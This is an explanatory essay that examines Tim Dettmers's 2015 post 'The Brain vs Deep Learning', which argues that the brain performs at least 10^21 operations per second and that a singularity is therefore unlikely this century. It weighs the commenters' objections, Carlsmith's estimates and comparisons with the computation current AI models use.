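# Tim Dettmers's "The Brain vs Deep Learning" and its argument that the singularity is nowhere near

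## What Dettmers argued in 2015

*The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I* is a long blog post that Tim Dettmers published on 27 July 2015 about how much computation the human brain performs and what that implies for artificial intelligence. Its subtitle ends "Or Why the Singularity Is Nowhere Near". Dettmers works in deep learning, the branch of AI that trains networks of many layers of simple units on large amounts of data. In the post, he set out to show that a single brain cell processes information much like a convolutional network, a type of artificial network common in image recognition. He used that comparison to estimate the computing power of the whole brain, and argued from the estimate that a technological singularity this century is unlikely.

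Dettmers explained to a reader in the comments that by a singularity he meant a runaway process in which intelligent machines design more intelligent machines. He thought that such machines would need "all or most intellectual capacities a human can possess". A great deal of useful AI could exist without meeting this demanding definition. In another reply, he said he expected big changes within two decades even if AI remained only a tool.

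An NVIDIA author page from around 2015, *Tim Dettmers*, describes Dettmers as a master's student in informatics at the University of Lugano who had a background in applied mathematics and had spent three years writing software for automation companies. His own biography, *Research Interests*, says he later took a PhD at the University of Washington on ways to make deep learning cheaper to run. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* lists him as an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI. He also created bitsandbytes, a software library that reduces the memory large models need. He was not a neuroscientist, and his expertise bears more on the hardware half of the argument than on the biological half.

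The post was the first of three Dettmers planned. The second was to cover the main brain regions and how they connect, and the third was to cover psychological processes such as memory and learning. When a reader asked about them, he said he might get to them once he had started his PhD. The neuroscience category of his blog still has only the first part, so he seems never to have published the other two there.

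### The forecast he was answering

Headlines in 2015 warned that AI might surpass human intelligence as early as 2030. Dettmers traced this prediction to Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist. Kurzweil extends the exponential growth curve of computing power into the future and finds the year when it reaches his estimate of the brain's computing power.

As Dettmers reports the result, hardware would match the brain around 2020, and "strong AI", meaning AI at least as intelligent as a human, would follow around 2030. The ten-year gap allows time to develop the software, which developers can only do once they have fast machines to try it on. Dettmers agreed that software has to wait for fast hardware. Good ideas in deep learning from the 1990s became practical only when researchers began to run them on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once.

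These dates are close to Kurzweil's own, with two differences. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil gave 2029 for human-level AI but 2045 for the singularity, a date that Dettmers leaves out and one of his commenters supplied. Kurzweil's date of about 2020 for brain-level hardware was for a thousand-dollar computer. He expected supercomputers, which Dettmers compares with the brain, to reach that level sooner. The two men therefore disagree somewhat more than the post suggests.

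Dettmers argued that both of Kurzweil's inputs, the growth of computing power and the estimate for the brain, were out of date. He writes that Kurzweil calculated the brain estimate by multiplying the number of neurons by the number of connections per neuron and the number of times a neuron fires per second. This treats a neuron as a simple device that adds up incoming pulses and sends out its own. Dettmers's objection to this view starts from what happens inside the cell.

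### One signal through a neuron

The adult brain has about 86 billion neurons. They pass signals to each other at synapses, where the sending cell releases small molecules called neurotransmitters into a narrow gap. Some of these molecules drift across and bind to receptors, which are proteins on the receiving cell that fit only molecules of the right shape. The receptors then open channels that let charged particles flow into the receiving cell.

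Most synapses sit on dendrites, the neuron's branching, root-like extensions. The charge spreads along these branches towards the cell body. If the voltage there passes a threshold, the neuron usually fires, sending an electrical pulse down its axon, a long fibre with many endings. At each ending, the pulse releases neurotransmitters into the next synapse, and the cycle repeats.

In the older view, dendrites were passive cables. Dettmers's argument depends on dendritic spikes, which do not fit that view. When enough charge builds up within a dendrite, it can discharge whether or not the whole neuron fires. The discharge opens further channels in neighbouring branches and lets in more charge. This often helps the neuron fire, but in rare cases it prevents firing. Neuroscientists had known of dendritic spikes for some years, but they are very hard to record because the experimenter has to attach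 a tiny clamp to a dendrite almost blindly. Dettmers dates the proof that they matter for information processing to 2013. His references include a *Nature* paper from that year by Smith and colleagues, who recorded the spikes in the cortex of living animals.

### The neuron as a convolutional network

An artificial neural network is also made of units that add up inputs. Each connection has a weight, a number that training adjusts, and a unit multiplies each input by its weight before adding. A convolutional network applies the same small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position in an image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and sums the products, so a filter for vertical edges, for example, finds them anywhere in the image.

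Dettmers matched these operations to the stages of the signal. The strength of a synapse depends on how much neurotransmitter the sender releases and how many receptors are available to receive it, and he treated the product of the two as the connection's weight. He had argued in an earlier post that diffusion can be described mathematically as a convolution, so he treated the spread of charge through the dendrites as the convolution, with the dendrites' branches and a few time steps forming the filter's grid.

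Dettmers argues that dendritic spikes correspond to max-pooling, in which a network keeps only the largest value from each small neighbourhood, making it less sensitive to an object's exact position. A dendritic spike also lets one strong local signal dominate the branches around it, although Dettmers notes that it amplifies the neighbouring signals, whereas max-pooling discards them. His evidence that the two also share a function is weaker. He says that these spikes in the visual system depend on an object's orientation, but also that the purpose of max-pooling is to make a network tolerate small changes of that kind.

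A neuron that has reached its threshold does not always fire. In the last match, Dettmers compared this to dropout, a training technique that switches off units at random so that no unit comes to depend on any other single unit. He saw a difference here too, since the two kinds of randomness follow different probability distributions.

All of this extends the linear-nonlinear-Poisson (LNP) model, a standard description of a neuron as a filter, followed by a nonlinear function, followed by random firing. Dettmers concluded that one neuron resembles a small network with two convolutional layers. The resemblance partly reflects his choice of model, since he writes that other good models would have served and that he chose this one primarily because it is close to deep learning.

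A commenter named Rick raised a more specific objection. In the visual cortex, neurons that respond to the same orientation lie together in columns, each covering its own part of the visual field. On that evidence, a neuron acts as one filter at one position, while a convolutional layer has many filters and applies each across the entire image. Dettmers agreed that treating a neuron as a single filter was the best interpretation and that it would change his estimate. He still maintained that deep learning resembles the brain in some way and that nobody could yet hope to build networks as capable as brains.

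Dettmers thought the singularity was far off, but he was confident in deep learning as a method. He saw the similarity between neurons and convolutional networks as strong reason to think deep learning was "on the right path". He told a reader who found him too pessimistic that researchers mostly needed to carry on, add some hierarchical structure and wait for faster computers.

### Why he thought older estimates too low

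Dettmers named three recent findings that, in his view, raised estimates of the brain's computing power by many orders of magnitude. Dendrites process signals themselves. Neurons can learn without firing, through proteins and local voltages. Neurons also change the activity of their genes to suit the task. His calculation includes only the first finding. He left out the chemistry of proteins and genes because he considered it too complex to model, so he called his figure a lower bound.

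Dettmers also gave a more general reason to distrust Kurzweil's figure. He wrote that knowledge of neuroscience doubles about every year, so the neuroscience of 2005, on which Kurzweil relied, amounted to about 0.098% of what scientists knew in 2015. The arithmetic is right for ten doublings, but Dettmers gives no source for the rate, does not say how one would measure it, and immediately adds that the doubling time in 2005 was closer to two years. If knowledge had doubled every two years throughout, the share would be about 3%. For the share to be below 1%, as he claims, knowledge would have had to double about every eighteen months. Even a correct figure would not help him much, because new knowledge can lower an estimate as easily as raise it, so the case against Kurzweil's number has to rest on particular findings.

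Dettmers wrote that neurons "change their genome on a daily basis" to meet the demands of information processing, and compared a neuron to a programmer who adds and removes software libraries as needed. He gave no reference, and three commenters asked for one. In reply to the second, Pavel Surmenok, he cited a paper that he acknowledged had more to do with DNA methylation than with direct changes to the genome. Methylation attaches small chemical tags to DNA that turn genes up or down without changing the genetic sequence. The third commenter, John Smith, made this distinction in 2017. Dettmers replied with a popular article on the discovery that no two neurons are genetically alike, but neurons can differ from one another without changing their genomes every day.

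Research on methylation supports a more modest version of what he wrote. In *Tet3 regulates synaptic transmission and homeostatic plasticity* (2015), researchers altered the levels of enzymes that help remove methyl tags in neurons of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Signals between neurons grew stronger when there was less of the enzymes and weaker when there was more. A 2020 review, *Epigenetic Mechanisms of Learning and Memory*, reports that some of the tags appear and disappear within hours of learning, and that mice given a drug that inhibits methylation remembered a frightening experience less well. *Writing the Engram*, a 2025 review, describes methylation as preparing "genetically identical cells" to take part in a memory.

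The daily changes are real and affect how neurons behave, but they regulate genes rather than edit them. They also matter little for an estimate in operations per second. Dettmers himself says this machinery handles demands that last from minutes to hours, and a process that slow may store a lot of information while adding few operations per second.

### Brain simulations as evidence

Dettmers thought brain simulations were poor evidence for some forecasters' view that human-like AI would come soon after a computer could simulate a whole brain. A typical simulation starts from random signals and applies rules for how neurons influence each other until the activity settles into a stable pattern, which researchers then compare with recordings from real brains. A good match suggests that the rules are roughly right, but it does not show what the activity means, such as whether a circuit has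 detected an apple or an orange. Neuroscientists had criticised the European Union's large brain simulation project on similar grounds. Dettmers added that such models omit much of the biology, including dendritic spikes, and store no memories. He would have taken a simulation more seriously if it could do well on standard image tests such as MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

Jonathan, another commenter, objected that this describes only one kind of simulation, and that researchers use many other models to test how the brain performs particular functions. As an example, he linked to a 2012 paper in *Science* that presents Spaun, a model of 2.5 million simulated neurons that recognises handwritten digits and uses them in memory and reasoning tasks. That comes close to the demonstration Dettmers had asked for. Dettmers agreed with him and promised an update, but the passage has not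 changed. This does not weaken his main argument, because Kurzweil's forecast, as Dettmers presents it, extrapolates computing power and does not need a simulated brain.

### The argument in three premises

Dettmers described his result as a boundary and not a prediction. In a reply of November 2017 he told a reader that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he did not define there, would take at least a century at the current rate of progress. The post does not lay out its reasoning in numbered steps, but it comes to this:

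1. The human brain performs at least 10^21 operations per second, a figure Dettmers derives by applying the convolutional model to the whole brain.
2. Human-level AI needs about as much computation as the brain, since nobody can assume that engineers will find better algorithms than evolution did.
3. Computers will not supply that much for many decades: his projections run from 2037 to 2078, and he favours the late end.

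Conclusion: a technological singularity in this century is unlikely.

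## How he reached 10^21 operations per second, and the objections

The first premise rests on a single multiplication. Dettmers set it out in a table whose image has since disappeared from the post, but a reader, Takayuki Muranushi, wrote out the factors in a comment:

8.6×10^10 × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) = 1.075×10^21

| Factor | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 8.6×10^10 | neurons in the brain |
| 200 | times per second that each neuron fires |
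| 10,000 × 5 | synapses per neuron, over five time steps |
| 5 × 50 × 5 | branches per dendrite, dendrites per neuron, and five time steps again |

Dettmers gives his result in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, where one operation is an addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. His estimate for an average neuron is 12.5 billion FLOP/s.

In Dettmers's comparison of a neuron with a convolutional network, the first bracket represents the image and the second represents the filter. He multiplied the brackets because a convolution normally requires a number of operations equal to the image size times the filter size, since the filter is applied at every position.

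The time steps account for charge from recent inputs that lingers in the dendrites. Dettmers had no direct measurement of how long this lasts, so he started from the 80 to 200 milliseconds that people need to recognise an object reliably. At the 30 frames per second of ordinary video, that is 2.4 to 6 frames, and he settled on five. But recognition time is the time a signal takes to spread through the visual system, so it is weak evidence of how long charge stays in one cell. Five steps also fit badly with the factor of 200, because a neuron that updates 200 times a second would complete them in only 25 milliseconds.

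### Which cells account for the total

The formula treats every neuron as average, but the post also gives separate dimensions for two very different cell types in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that holds most of its neurons. Granule cells are tiny and number about 50 billion. Each has about 15 input synapses and four dendrites with three branches each:

(15 × 5) × (3 × 4 × 5) × 200 × 5×10^10 = 4.5×10^16

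Purkinje cells are huge, and there are only about 100 million of them. Dettmers gave each one 100,000 synapses and 1,000 dendrites with ten branches each:

(100,000 × 5) × (10 × 1,000 × 5) × 200 × 10^8 = 5×10^20

By these figures, about one neuron in a thousand supplies roughly half of the brain's computing power, while the granule cells, which make up more than half of all neurons, supply almost none.

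Witali Dunin-Barkowski, another commenter, pointed out that the total works out to an average of about 10^10 operations per second per neuron, which could not be right for granule cells. He counted about 505 synapses per granule cell, most of them outgoing, and about ten firings per second, which makes roughly 5,000 operations per second. He also found mistakes in the account of how receptors work, and advised readers not to take the post's conclusions about the singularity seriously. Dettmers acknowledged errors and promised to fix them, but the total in the post is still 1.075×10^21.

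Correcting the granule cell figures would not lower Dettmers's estimate much. If the Purkinje cells keep their own dimensions and the other 36 billion neurons keep the average, the total is still about 9.5×10^20 operations per second.

The averages also conflict with figures Dettmers gives earlier in the post, where he puts the adult brain at about 10 trillion synapses and 300 billion dendrites. The formula implies 860 trillion synapses and 4.3 trillion dendrites. Its synapse count is more realistic than his earlier one, but using his earlier dendrite count would cut the total to about 7.5×10^19.

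### Multiplying synapses by branches

The most damaging objection is to multiplying the two brackets together. A commenter named Herbert pointed out that a synapse sits on one branch and directly changes the voltage only there, so there is no reason to do a separate calculation for every pairing of a synapse with a branch. For a Purkinje cell, one could add up the 100,000 inputs where they arrive and then work out how the charge spreads among the 10,000 branches. Adding up the inputs would take most of the computation, and the estimate for the brain would be close to Kurzweil's.

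Dettmers first answered with the standard formula for the amount of computation a convolution requires. When Herbert pressed him, he conceded that this was "problematic in my model". He defended it by arguing that diffusion is continuous and computers work in discrete steps, so any model that allows a comparison has to be an approximation, and he called his own approximation ugly but fair. This does not answer the objection, because Herbert's alternative also used discrete steps. In it, the computer keeps a list of the voltages in all the branches and updates them using a table of which branches connect.

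Dettmers conceded to Rick that a neuron is best seen as a single filter, which supports the same conclusion. If that filter also stays at one position, as Rick suggested, it needs about one multiplication per input, and the calculation no longer multiplies the two brackets together.

Muranushi proposed a smaller reduction. Dettmers had written that convolving over two dimensions is the same as convolving over one and then the other. Muranushi replied that, if so, a computer can store the result of the first pass, and a 3×4 filter takes 3 + 4 operations at each position instead of 12. He applied this to the time steps and lowered his total to 4.4×10^19. However, he was unsure where the time steps belonged, and he still multiplied synapses by branches.

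Daniel Smith then pointed out that the claim behind this saving holds only for separable filters, whose grid of weights is the product of one column and one row. Where dendrites do not behave like separable filters, Muranushi's saving disappears, but so does Dettmers's reason for merging the two dimensions into one grid. Dettmers thanked Smith and said he would update the mathematics.

The fullest reply came in 2021 from a critic who had read about neuron simulations but never built one. Like Herbert, he added synapses and branches instead of multiplying them, which turns 2.5 million pairings into 10,250 separate items. He also dropped the two factors of five, because a simulation can keep a few running values for each neuron and update them at every step instead of going back over the last five. Most synapses have received no signal in the past few hundred milliseconds, and skipping them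 reduces the computation by roughly another factor of ten.

Together, these changes make the total about 50,000 times smaller. The critic meant this only as an argument against 10^21 and asked readers not to treat the result as his own estimate, since he had none. In December 2025 he added a note saying that he no longer stood by many details in the opening part of his reply, but was more confident than ever in this argument.

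### How often neurons fire

The factor of 200 firings per second comes from the older model that Dettmers attributes to Kurzweil. One critic objected in 2015 that neurons fire less than once per second on average, and the evidence mostly supports him. Carlsmith reviewed that evidence for the funder Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Neurons can exceed 100 firings per second, but recordings in living animals usually show between 0.01 and 10. Even these rates may be too high, because the usual recording methods tend to pick out active cells and miss silent ones.

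Energy use gives an independent check on the average firing rate, since a neuron uses energy each time it fires. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie that put the average in the cortex at 0.16 firings per second. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body uses. Carlsmith settled on a range of 0.1 to 1 firings per second.

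This does not mean one can simply divide the total by 200 or more, because Purkinje cells are among the known exceptions to the low average, and on the post's own dimensions they supply about half of the total. Dettmers also told Herbert that dendrites process information when they are not firing. If the 200 is really how many times per second a model has to update each neuron, it is reasonable, and many simulations update more often. But frequent updating alone does not produce 10^21 operations per second. Carlsmith calculates that updating every synapse in the brain a thousand times a second would take 10^17 to 10^18 updates, so each update would have to require at least a thousand operations to reach that total.

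### The case for a high figure

Dettmers's lower bound leaves out more than proteins and genes. He omitted:

- signals that travel backwards from the cell body into the dendrites
- processing in the axon's endings and in the small spines on which many synapses sit
- the shape of the dendritic tree
- electrical synapses, and synapses that do not connect an axon to a dendrite
- packets that carry several neurotransmitters at once
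- glia, the brain's other main type of cell

Dettmers counted no operations for learning, because nobody knew how the brain learns. He also left out some processes because they were too specialised for the post, and others because he lacked the data to model them.

These omissions make the figure a lower bound only if Dettmers did not overestimate the part he included. He estimated the size of only one omission, the backward signals, which he thought might almost double the total. That is small compared with the possible overcount from multiplying synapses by branches. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a summary of his findings, Carlsmith judges that many of the other mechanisms probably add little to the computation required, because each is slower than ordinary signalling between neurons, less precise in space, less common or less clearly relevant to what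 the brain does.

The idea that a single neuron is complicated has more support. In a 2021 paper in *Neuron*, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained an artificial network to imitate a detailed simulation of one pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the cortex. Carlsmith describes a convolutional network with seven layers of 128 channels each. Given random inputs, it accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage. This network is deeper than the two convolutional layers Dettmers had compared a neuron to.

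Much of this depth comes from NMDA receptors, whose channels open fully only when neurotransmitter arrives while the local voltage is already raised. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025), a review, reports that a one-layer network was enough once Beniaguev and his colleagues removed the effect of these receptors. The review also describes dendrites that spike in response to either of two inputs alone, but not to both at once. A single classic artificial neuron cannot perform this operation, known as "exclusive or".

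Carlsmith notes that the Beniaguev model could suggest a total of about 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain, the same as Dettmers's figure. But the size of a trained network shows how much computation is enough to imitate a cell, and a different model might need much less. Carlsmith also cites a 2018 study in which Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues simulated another type of pyramidal cell with lifelike inputs. A model with a single nonlinear step for the whole dendritic tree predicted the cell's voltage with over 90% accuracy. The two results do not contradict each other, because they concern different cells and inputs. Some dendritic effects appear only with particular patterns of input, and researchers cannot yet record those patterns well enough in living animals to know how much the effects matter.

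More recent work still studies dendrites but has not settled on a number. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that a cortical neuron is not a biological version of an artificial one, because its branches differ in their distance from the cell body and in their electrical properties. It stops short of calling neurons "little networks" and claims only that the structure of the dendrites helps determine how input becomes output. *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology* (2026) finds that the role of the dendritic tree's shape, which Dettmers left out, depends on the network's operating conditions. *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (2026) argues that a neuron's computational capacity depends on the resolution at which one examines it, much as the measured length of a coast depends on the ruler. If that is right, a count of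 the brain's operations means little unless one specifies how much detail matters.

According to Carlsmith, Kurzweil's 2005 book includes an upper estimate of 10^19 calculations per second, which allows a thousand calculations for each signal through a synapse to cover complicated effects in the dendrites. Dettmers's figure of 10^21 is only about a hundred times higher.

### Energy limits and Carlsmith's range

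Landauer's principle provides a check on the estimate that does not depend on how neurons work. It states that erasing one bit of information takes at least Boltzmann's constant times the temperature times the natural logarithm of 2 in energy, or about 3×10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for at most 7×10^21 erasures per second. Dirk Bruere, a commenter on the post, arrived at a similar limit and expected the brain to operate several orders of magnitude below it.

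Ordinary arithmetic on a computer erases bits, since two numbers go in and only one comes out. At 10^21 operations per second, the brain would have enough energy for only six or seven erasures per operation, while a standard operation works on 32-bit numbers. Carlsmith puts the ceiling at about 10^21 FLOP/s for 8-bit numbers, and at about 10^19 for multiplier circuits like those in current chips. To perform Dettmers's 10^21 operations per second the way a computer does, the brain would therefore have to work at or beyond the physical limit. But Simon Laughlin and colleagues, whom Carlsmith also cites, estimated in 1998 that synapses and neurons use between 100,000 and 100 million times the minimum energy.

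The check based on the brain's energy use is strong but not conclusive. The brain does not have to work by computer arithmetic, and in theory a system can do complicated computations while erasing very few bits. A computer imitating such a system might need more operations than the brain's energy use suggests.

This limit comes from one of four methods in Carlsmith's report, which asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any mental task a human brain can, given the right software. He relied most on counting the brain's signals. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 0.1 to 1 firings per second, the brain sends 10^13 to 10^15 signals through synapses each second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 operations for each signal, plus a similar total for computing when neurons fire. This gave a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and he thought learning would plausibly fit within it.

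Another method takes a part of the brain whose work computers can already imitate and scales up the computing required to the whole brain. Comparing image-recognition networks with the visual cortex gave 10^13 to 3×10^17 operations per second. Networks that imitate the retina gave 10^16 to 10^20, but Carlsmith trusted these estimates less, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain. The last method compares how fast brains and computers move information. The research group AI Impacts used it to estimate 10^16 to 3×10^17, though Carlsmith had not checked this figure.

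Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. Dettmers's lower bound is thus close to Carlsmith's upper bound.

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts but warned that the way he found them may have favoured low figures. Participants at a workshop on simulating whole brains leaned higher. Carlsmith reports that in an informal poll they favoured levels of detail that would need between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s, though they were not a random sample either. A commenter on Dettmers's post recalled a talk in which Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, put the brain at 10^18 to 10^20 operations per second. A figure as high as 10^21 therefore remains possible, but Dettmers's calculation gives little reason to treat it as a minimum.

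## Whether human-level AI needs as much computation as the brain

The brain's computing power is a target for AI only if human-level AI needs as much computation as the brain. Dettmers thought it would. He called it "rather arrogant" to say that engineers will find better algorithms than the brain's when nobody knows in detail how the brain learns.

### Evolution and the energy budget

Brain tissue uses a lot of energy. Dettmers reports that the number of neurons in each species is almost exactly what its diet can support, and that humans could sustain such large brains only because cooking made food easier to digest. He reasoned that evolutionary pressure is strongest on the traits that use the most energy, so a brain should be about the best information processor the animal can feed. He also pointed to circuits that distantly related species still share after hundreds of millions of years,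 and took their survival as a sign that they are optimal.

Several commenters disagreed with Dettmers. When Carlos Perez called evolution slow and inefficient, Dettmers replied that it picks up genes that raise fitness by less than 1%, and challenged him to show where it falls short of the best strategy. A commenter called Friedrich der Große observed that evolution often takes a path it cannot reverse and has to build on top of it. That would also explain why old circuits survive, whether or not they are optimal. Another commenter, Adamant-ish, compared the argument to writing a program in a slow language, running it on the smallest computer that can handle it, and concluding that no version of the program could need much less computing power.

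Evolution tends to save energy, but Dettmers's estimate counts arithmetic operations. Charge spreads through a dendrite by itself, and the cell uses energy only to pump it back out afterwards, whereas a computer that simulates the spreading has to calculate every step. A tight energy budget may well have removed idle tissue from the brain, but it did not favour brains that take less computation to simulate.

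The limits on brain size also come from having a body. In a reply under the 2015 post, Dettmers said humans could feed more neurons, but babies with larger heads could not be born. His December 2025 essay, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, argues instead that energy is the limit, not the birth canal, because a pregnant woman could not supply enough energy for a bigger second brain. Neither limit applies to a computer. A machine that drew 200 kilowatts, ten thousand times the brain's 20 watts, would use about $20 of electricity an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

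Dettmers conceded much of this in the comments. He told a reader named William that systems much more efficient than the brain were "very much possible", but that nobody knew what they would look like. He used the brain as his benchmark because it exists, and he did not want to compare computers to "phantoms". He told another reader, Philippe, that he saw no evidence either way on whether intelligence needs the brain's complexity. Given these replies, the second premise is better read as his best guess about how much computation human-level AI needs than as a firm requirement.

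### Whether better algorithms can be part of a forecast

Dettmers had another reason to leave better algorithms out of his calculation. The claim that engineers will find them is unfalsifiable, he wrote, because success would prove it but no amount of failure could disprove it. He contrasted the claim with the standard model of particle physics, which is incomplete but makes predictions that engineers can use.

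Tor Økland Barstad, a commenter, answered that asserting that better algorithms will come may be unreasonable, but so is confidently assuming that they won't. This is a fair reply because Dettmers is making a forecast. To call a singularity this century unlikely, he has to estimate the probability of better algorithms, and leaving them out treats that probability as zero.

Dettmers's own later work gives a small example of better software raising an AI system's ability a long way without a matching rise in computation, though it isn't direct evidence about brains. *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026) describes an open-weight language model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, that solved almost none of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software. The model, which had 8 billion parameters, kept misspelling the names of functions when it tried to look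 them up. When Dettmers added a search for the closest matching name, its score rose to 7%. Making sure that its commands always ended correctly raised the score to 14%. Further changes, none of which made the model larger, took it to 24%, close to the 25% that OpenAI's GPT-4o then achieved.

### Birds, aeroplanes and transistors

Dettmers also discussed an argument he associated with Yann LeCun, that artificial intelligence might be simpler than the brain, just as aeroplane flight is simpler than bird flight. Bird flight is extremely complicated to describe fully, but the flow of air around a wing is enough to explain how an aeroplane flies, and aeroplanes arguably fly better.

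Dettmers saw some truth in this and agreed that engineers need not copy every detail, but he questioned which details they could leave out. He asked whether anyone would still call his model too complex if a neuron closely resembles a convolutional network. A commenter called MK defended him on different grounds, arguing that aeroplanes are simpler than birds only because their designers gave up other qualities of birds, such as robustness.

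Which features of the brain an AI must reproduce is a good question, but Dettmers's estimate does not answer it. Engineers could leave out feathers because they knew which features of a wing produce lift. Nobody has comparable knowledge of which features of a neuron produce thought. The neuron's resemblance to a convolutional network cannot provide that knowledge, because Dettmers chose his model of the neuron partly for that resemblance.

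A commenter named Anton found a more basic problem. A transistor, the tiny switch from which computer chips are made, does something very simple, but modelling its physics in detail takes a great deal of computation. Multiplying that amount of computation by the number of transistors in a processor would give an absurdly high figure for the processor's computing power. Anton argued that Dettmers had made the same mistake with neurons by treating the computation needed to model them as their own computing power.

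Mark Gubrud, another commenter, imagined a scientist who examines a computer with microscopes but knows little computer science. The scientist might call it arrogant to treat each device as simple logic and ignore its physics, and would then overestimate the computer's speed by many orders of magnitude.

Dettmers told Anton his point was "quite right" and added that researchers can remove 90% of a trained network's parameters without losing what it can express. But he thought a computationally rich model was still reasonable, because a system has to go through a lot of useless processing before it finds what is useful. That may be true of learning, but it does not show that a finished system needs as much computation to run, and his pruning example suggests that it needs less. He thanked Gubrud but said he had no time to respond in detail.

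Dettmers gave a better answer in a separate exchange, where he argued that the movement of electrons inside a chip carries no information beyond the ones and zeros, whereas dendrites do meaningful processing of their own. Christopher Nguyen, a commenter, corrected his account of semiconductor physics, and Dettmers accepted the correction but kept his main point. The difference is real, because engineers design chips so that details below the level of the switch do not matter, and nobody designed neurons that way. Experiments would have to determine how many of a neuron's details affect what a person can do, since counting the details cannot.

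### Upper and lower bounds

A commenter on Steven Byrnes's *Comments on "The Singularity Is Nowhere Near"* (2021), a critique of the 10^21 figure, pointed out that Dettmers's argument uses the wrong kind of bound. The amount of computation needed to simulate a brain is enough for human-level intelligence, so it is an upper bound on what such intelligence requires. To show that human-level AI is out of reach, Dettmers needs a lower bound, an amount below which no program could succeed.

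The commenter suggested shortcuts that might let human-level AI use less computation than the brain. If part of the brain performs a convolution the slow way, a programmer could use the fast Fourier transform, which gets the same result with far fewer operations. Some neurons might need only a single bit where a simulation uses a long decimal number.

A true lower bound on the computation needed for human-level AI is hard to find. The commenter suggested using the amount of computing a person can do by hand, since a computer that slow could hardly outperform the person imitating it. But people calculate so slowly that this bound has no practical use, and the commenter noted that a good enough algorithm might need even less. The brain provides at most a reference point, and AI could need far less computation than the brain does.

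### What current AI systems use

Joe, a commenter on the original post, proposed testing the premise by listing the things people do, estimating how much computation existing technology needs for each, and adding up the estimates. Language models now make part of that test possible.

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it performs about two operations (one multiplication and one addition) for every active parameter, meaning every parameter it uses for that token. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in late 2025, has about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. Dettmers wrote that he preferred it to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for coding. At 50 tokens per second, it needs:

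2 × 3.2×10^10 × 50 = 3.2×10^12 FLOP/s

This is about 300 million times less than 10^21, and about 300 times less than the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match a brain. The formula leaves out the extra computation needed to refer back to earlier parts of a long text, which can multiply the total several times but still leaves it far below both figures. A model reads faster than it writes because it can process many input tokens at once, but even reading 10,000 tokens per second would take only 6.4×10^14 FLOP/s.

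A comparison by task is fairer, since a model may work much faster or slower than a person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the independent evaluator METR rated models by how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the models complete half the time. The best model then available managed tasks of about an hour, mostly software tasks with answers that can be checked. At Dettmers's rate, a brain would perform 3.6×10^24 operations in an hour. Developers do not publish the size of the best models, but even one with a hundred times as many active parameters as Kimi K2 Thinking would have to process more than 500 billion tokens, the length of several million novels, to perform that many operations. Newer models manage longer tasks, but the brain also performs more operations during a longer task.

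So either the brain performs far fewer than 10^21 operations per second, or a machine can do an hour of skilled work with a tiny fraction of the brain's computation. Either possibility damages the argument by removing one of its two premises. The comparison cannot show that everything a person does takes equally little computation. Programming may use little of the brain's capacity, while seeing, moving and learning on the job may need much more.

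Comparing the brain with the computation used in training is more favourable to Dettmers's argument. A brain that performed 10^21 operations per second would perform about 10^30 in 30 years. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5×10^26 FLOP, or 2,000 times less, to train Grok 4 in 2025, the largest known training run at the time. Companies rarely disclose these figures and later runs may be larger, but a run ten times the size would still use 200 times less computation than the brain's total.

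However, the result depends almost entirely on the first premise. If the brain performs Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s instead of 10^21, 30 years of brain activity come to about 10^24 operations, and Grok 4 used 500 times more than that. A human childhood is also not much like a training run. A child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, while a language model starts from random numbers but learns from text that millions of people used their brains to write. A defender of Dettmers could say that the models benefit from all that earlier computation. This would explain how they need less computation themselves, but it would not show that human-level AI requires as much as the brain.

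### What Dettmers said machines could not do

When Joe made his proposal around 2017, Dettmers answered with examples of what was still missing, several of them specific enough to check. He expected AI to "dominate the world by 2035", but only as a set of tools giving narrow responses in narrow contexts.

Vision was Dettmers's main example of an ability that computers lacked. He wrote in the post that they could name objects but not understand them. He could not name a plant outside his window, but he could tell roughly how much water and sunshine it needed, and he thought machines would not manage this "for quite some time". He later added that no algorithm could see whether a situation was dangerous, funny or interesting, and that no method existed for joining two separate systems such as vision and language. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in 2023, it showed the model a picture of a phone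 with a bulky old monitor plug in its charging port, and the model explained the joke. Single systems now commonly handle both images and text. Dettmers also stressed the social uses of sight, which explaining a photograph does not demonstrate. His example was Genie, a girl who grew up in isolation and learned little language but could make strangers understand what she wanted without words.

Dettmers was also wrong about language. He told one reader that "real language understanding is already strong AI", and another that translating poetry, recipes or cultural texts was far beyond the algorithms of the time. Language was one of the first general abilities machines acquired. In January 2026, in *Use Agents or Be Left Behind?*, he recommended that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, write more than 90% of all code and text. He said there that AI had written over 95% of the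 text of *Why AGI Will Not Happen* from ideas he dictated, and that he had edited the result. He also reported that after more than 100 hours building agents to handle his email, he found it faster to do by hand.

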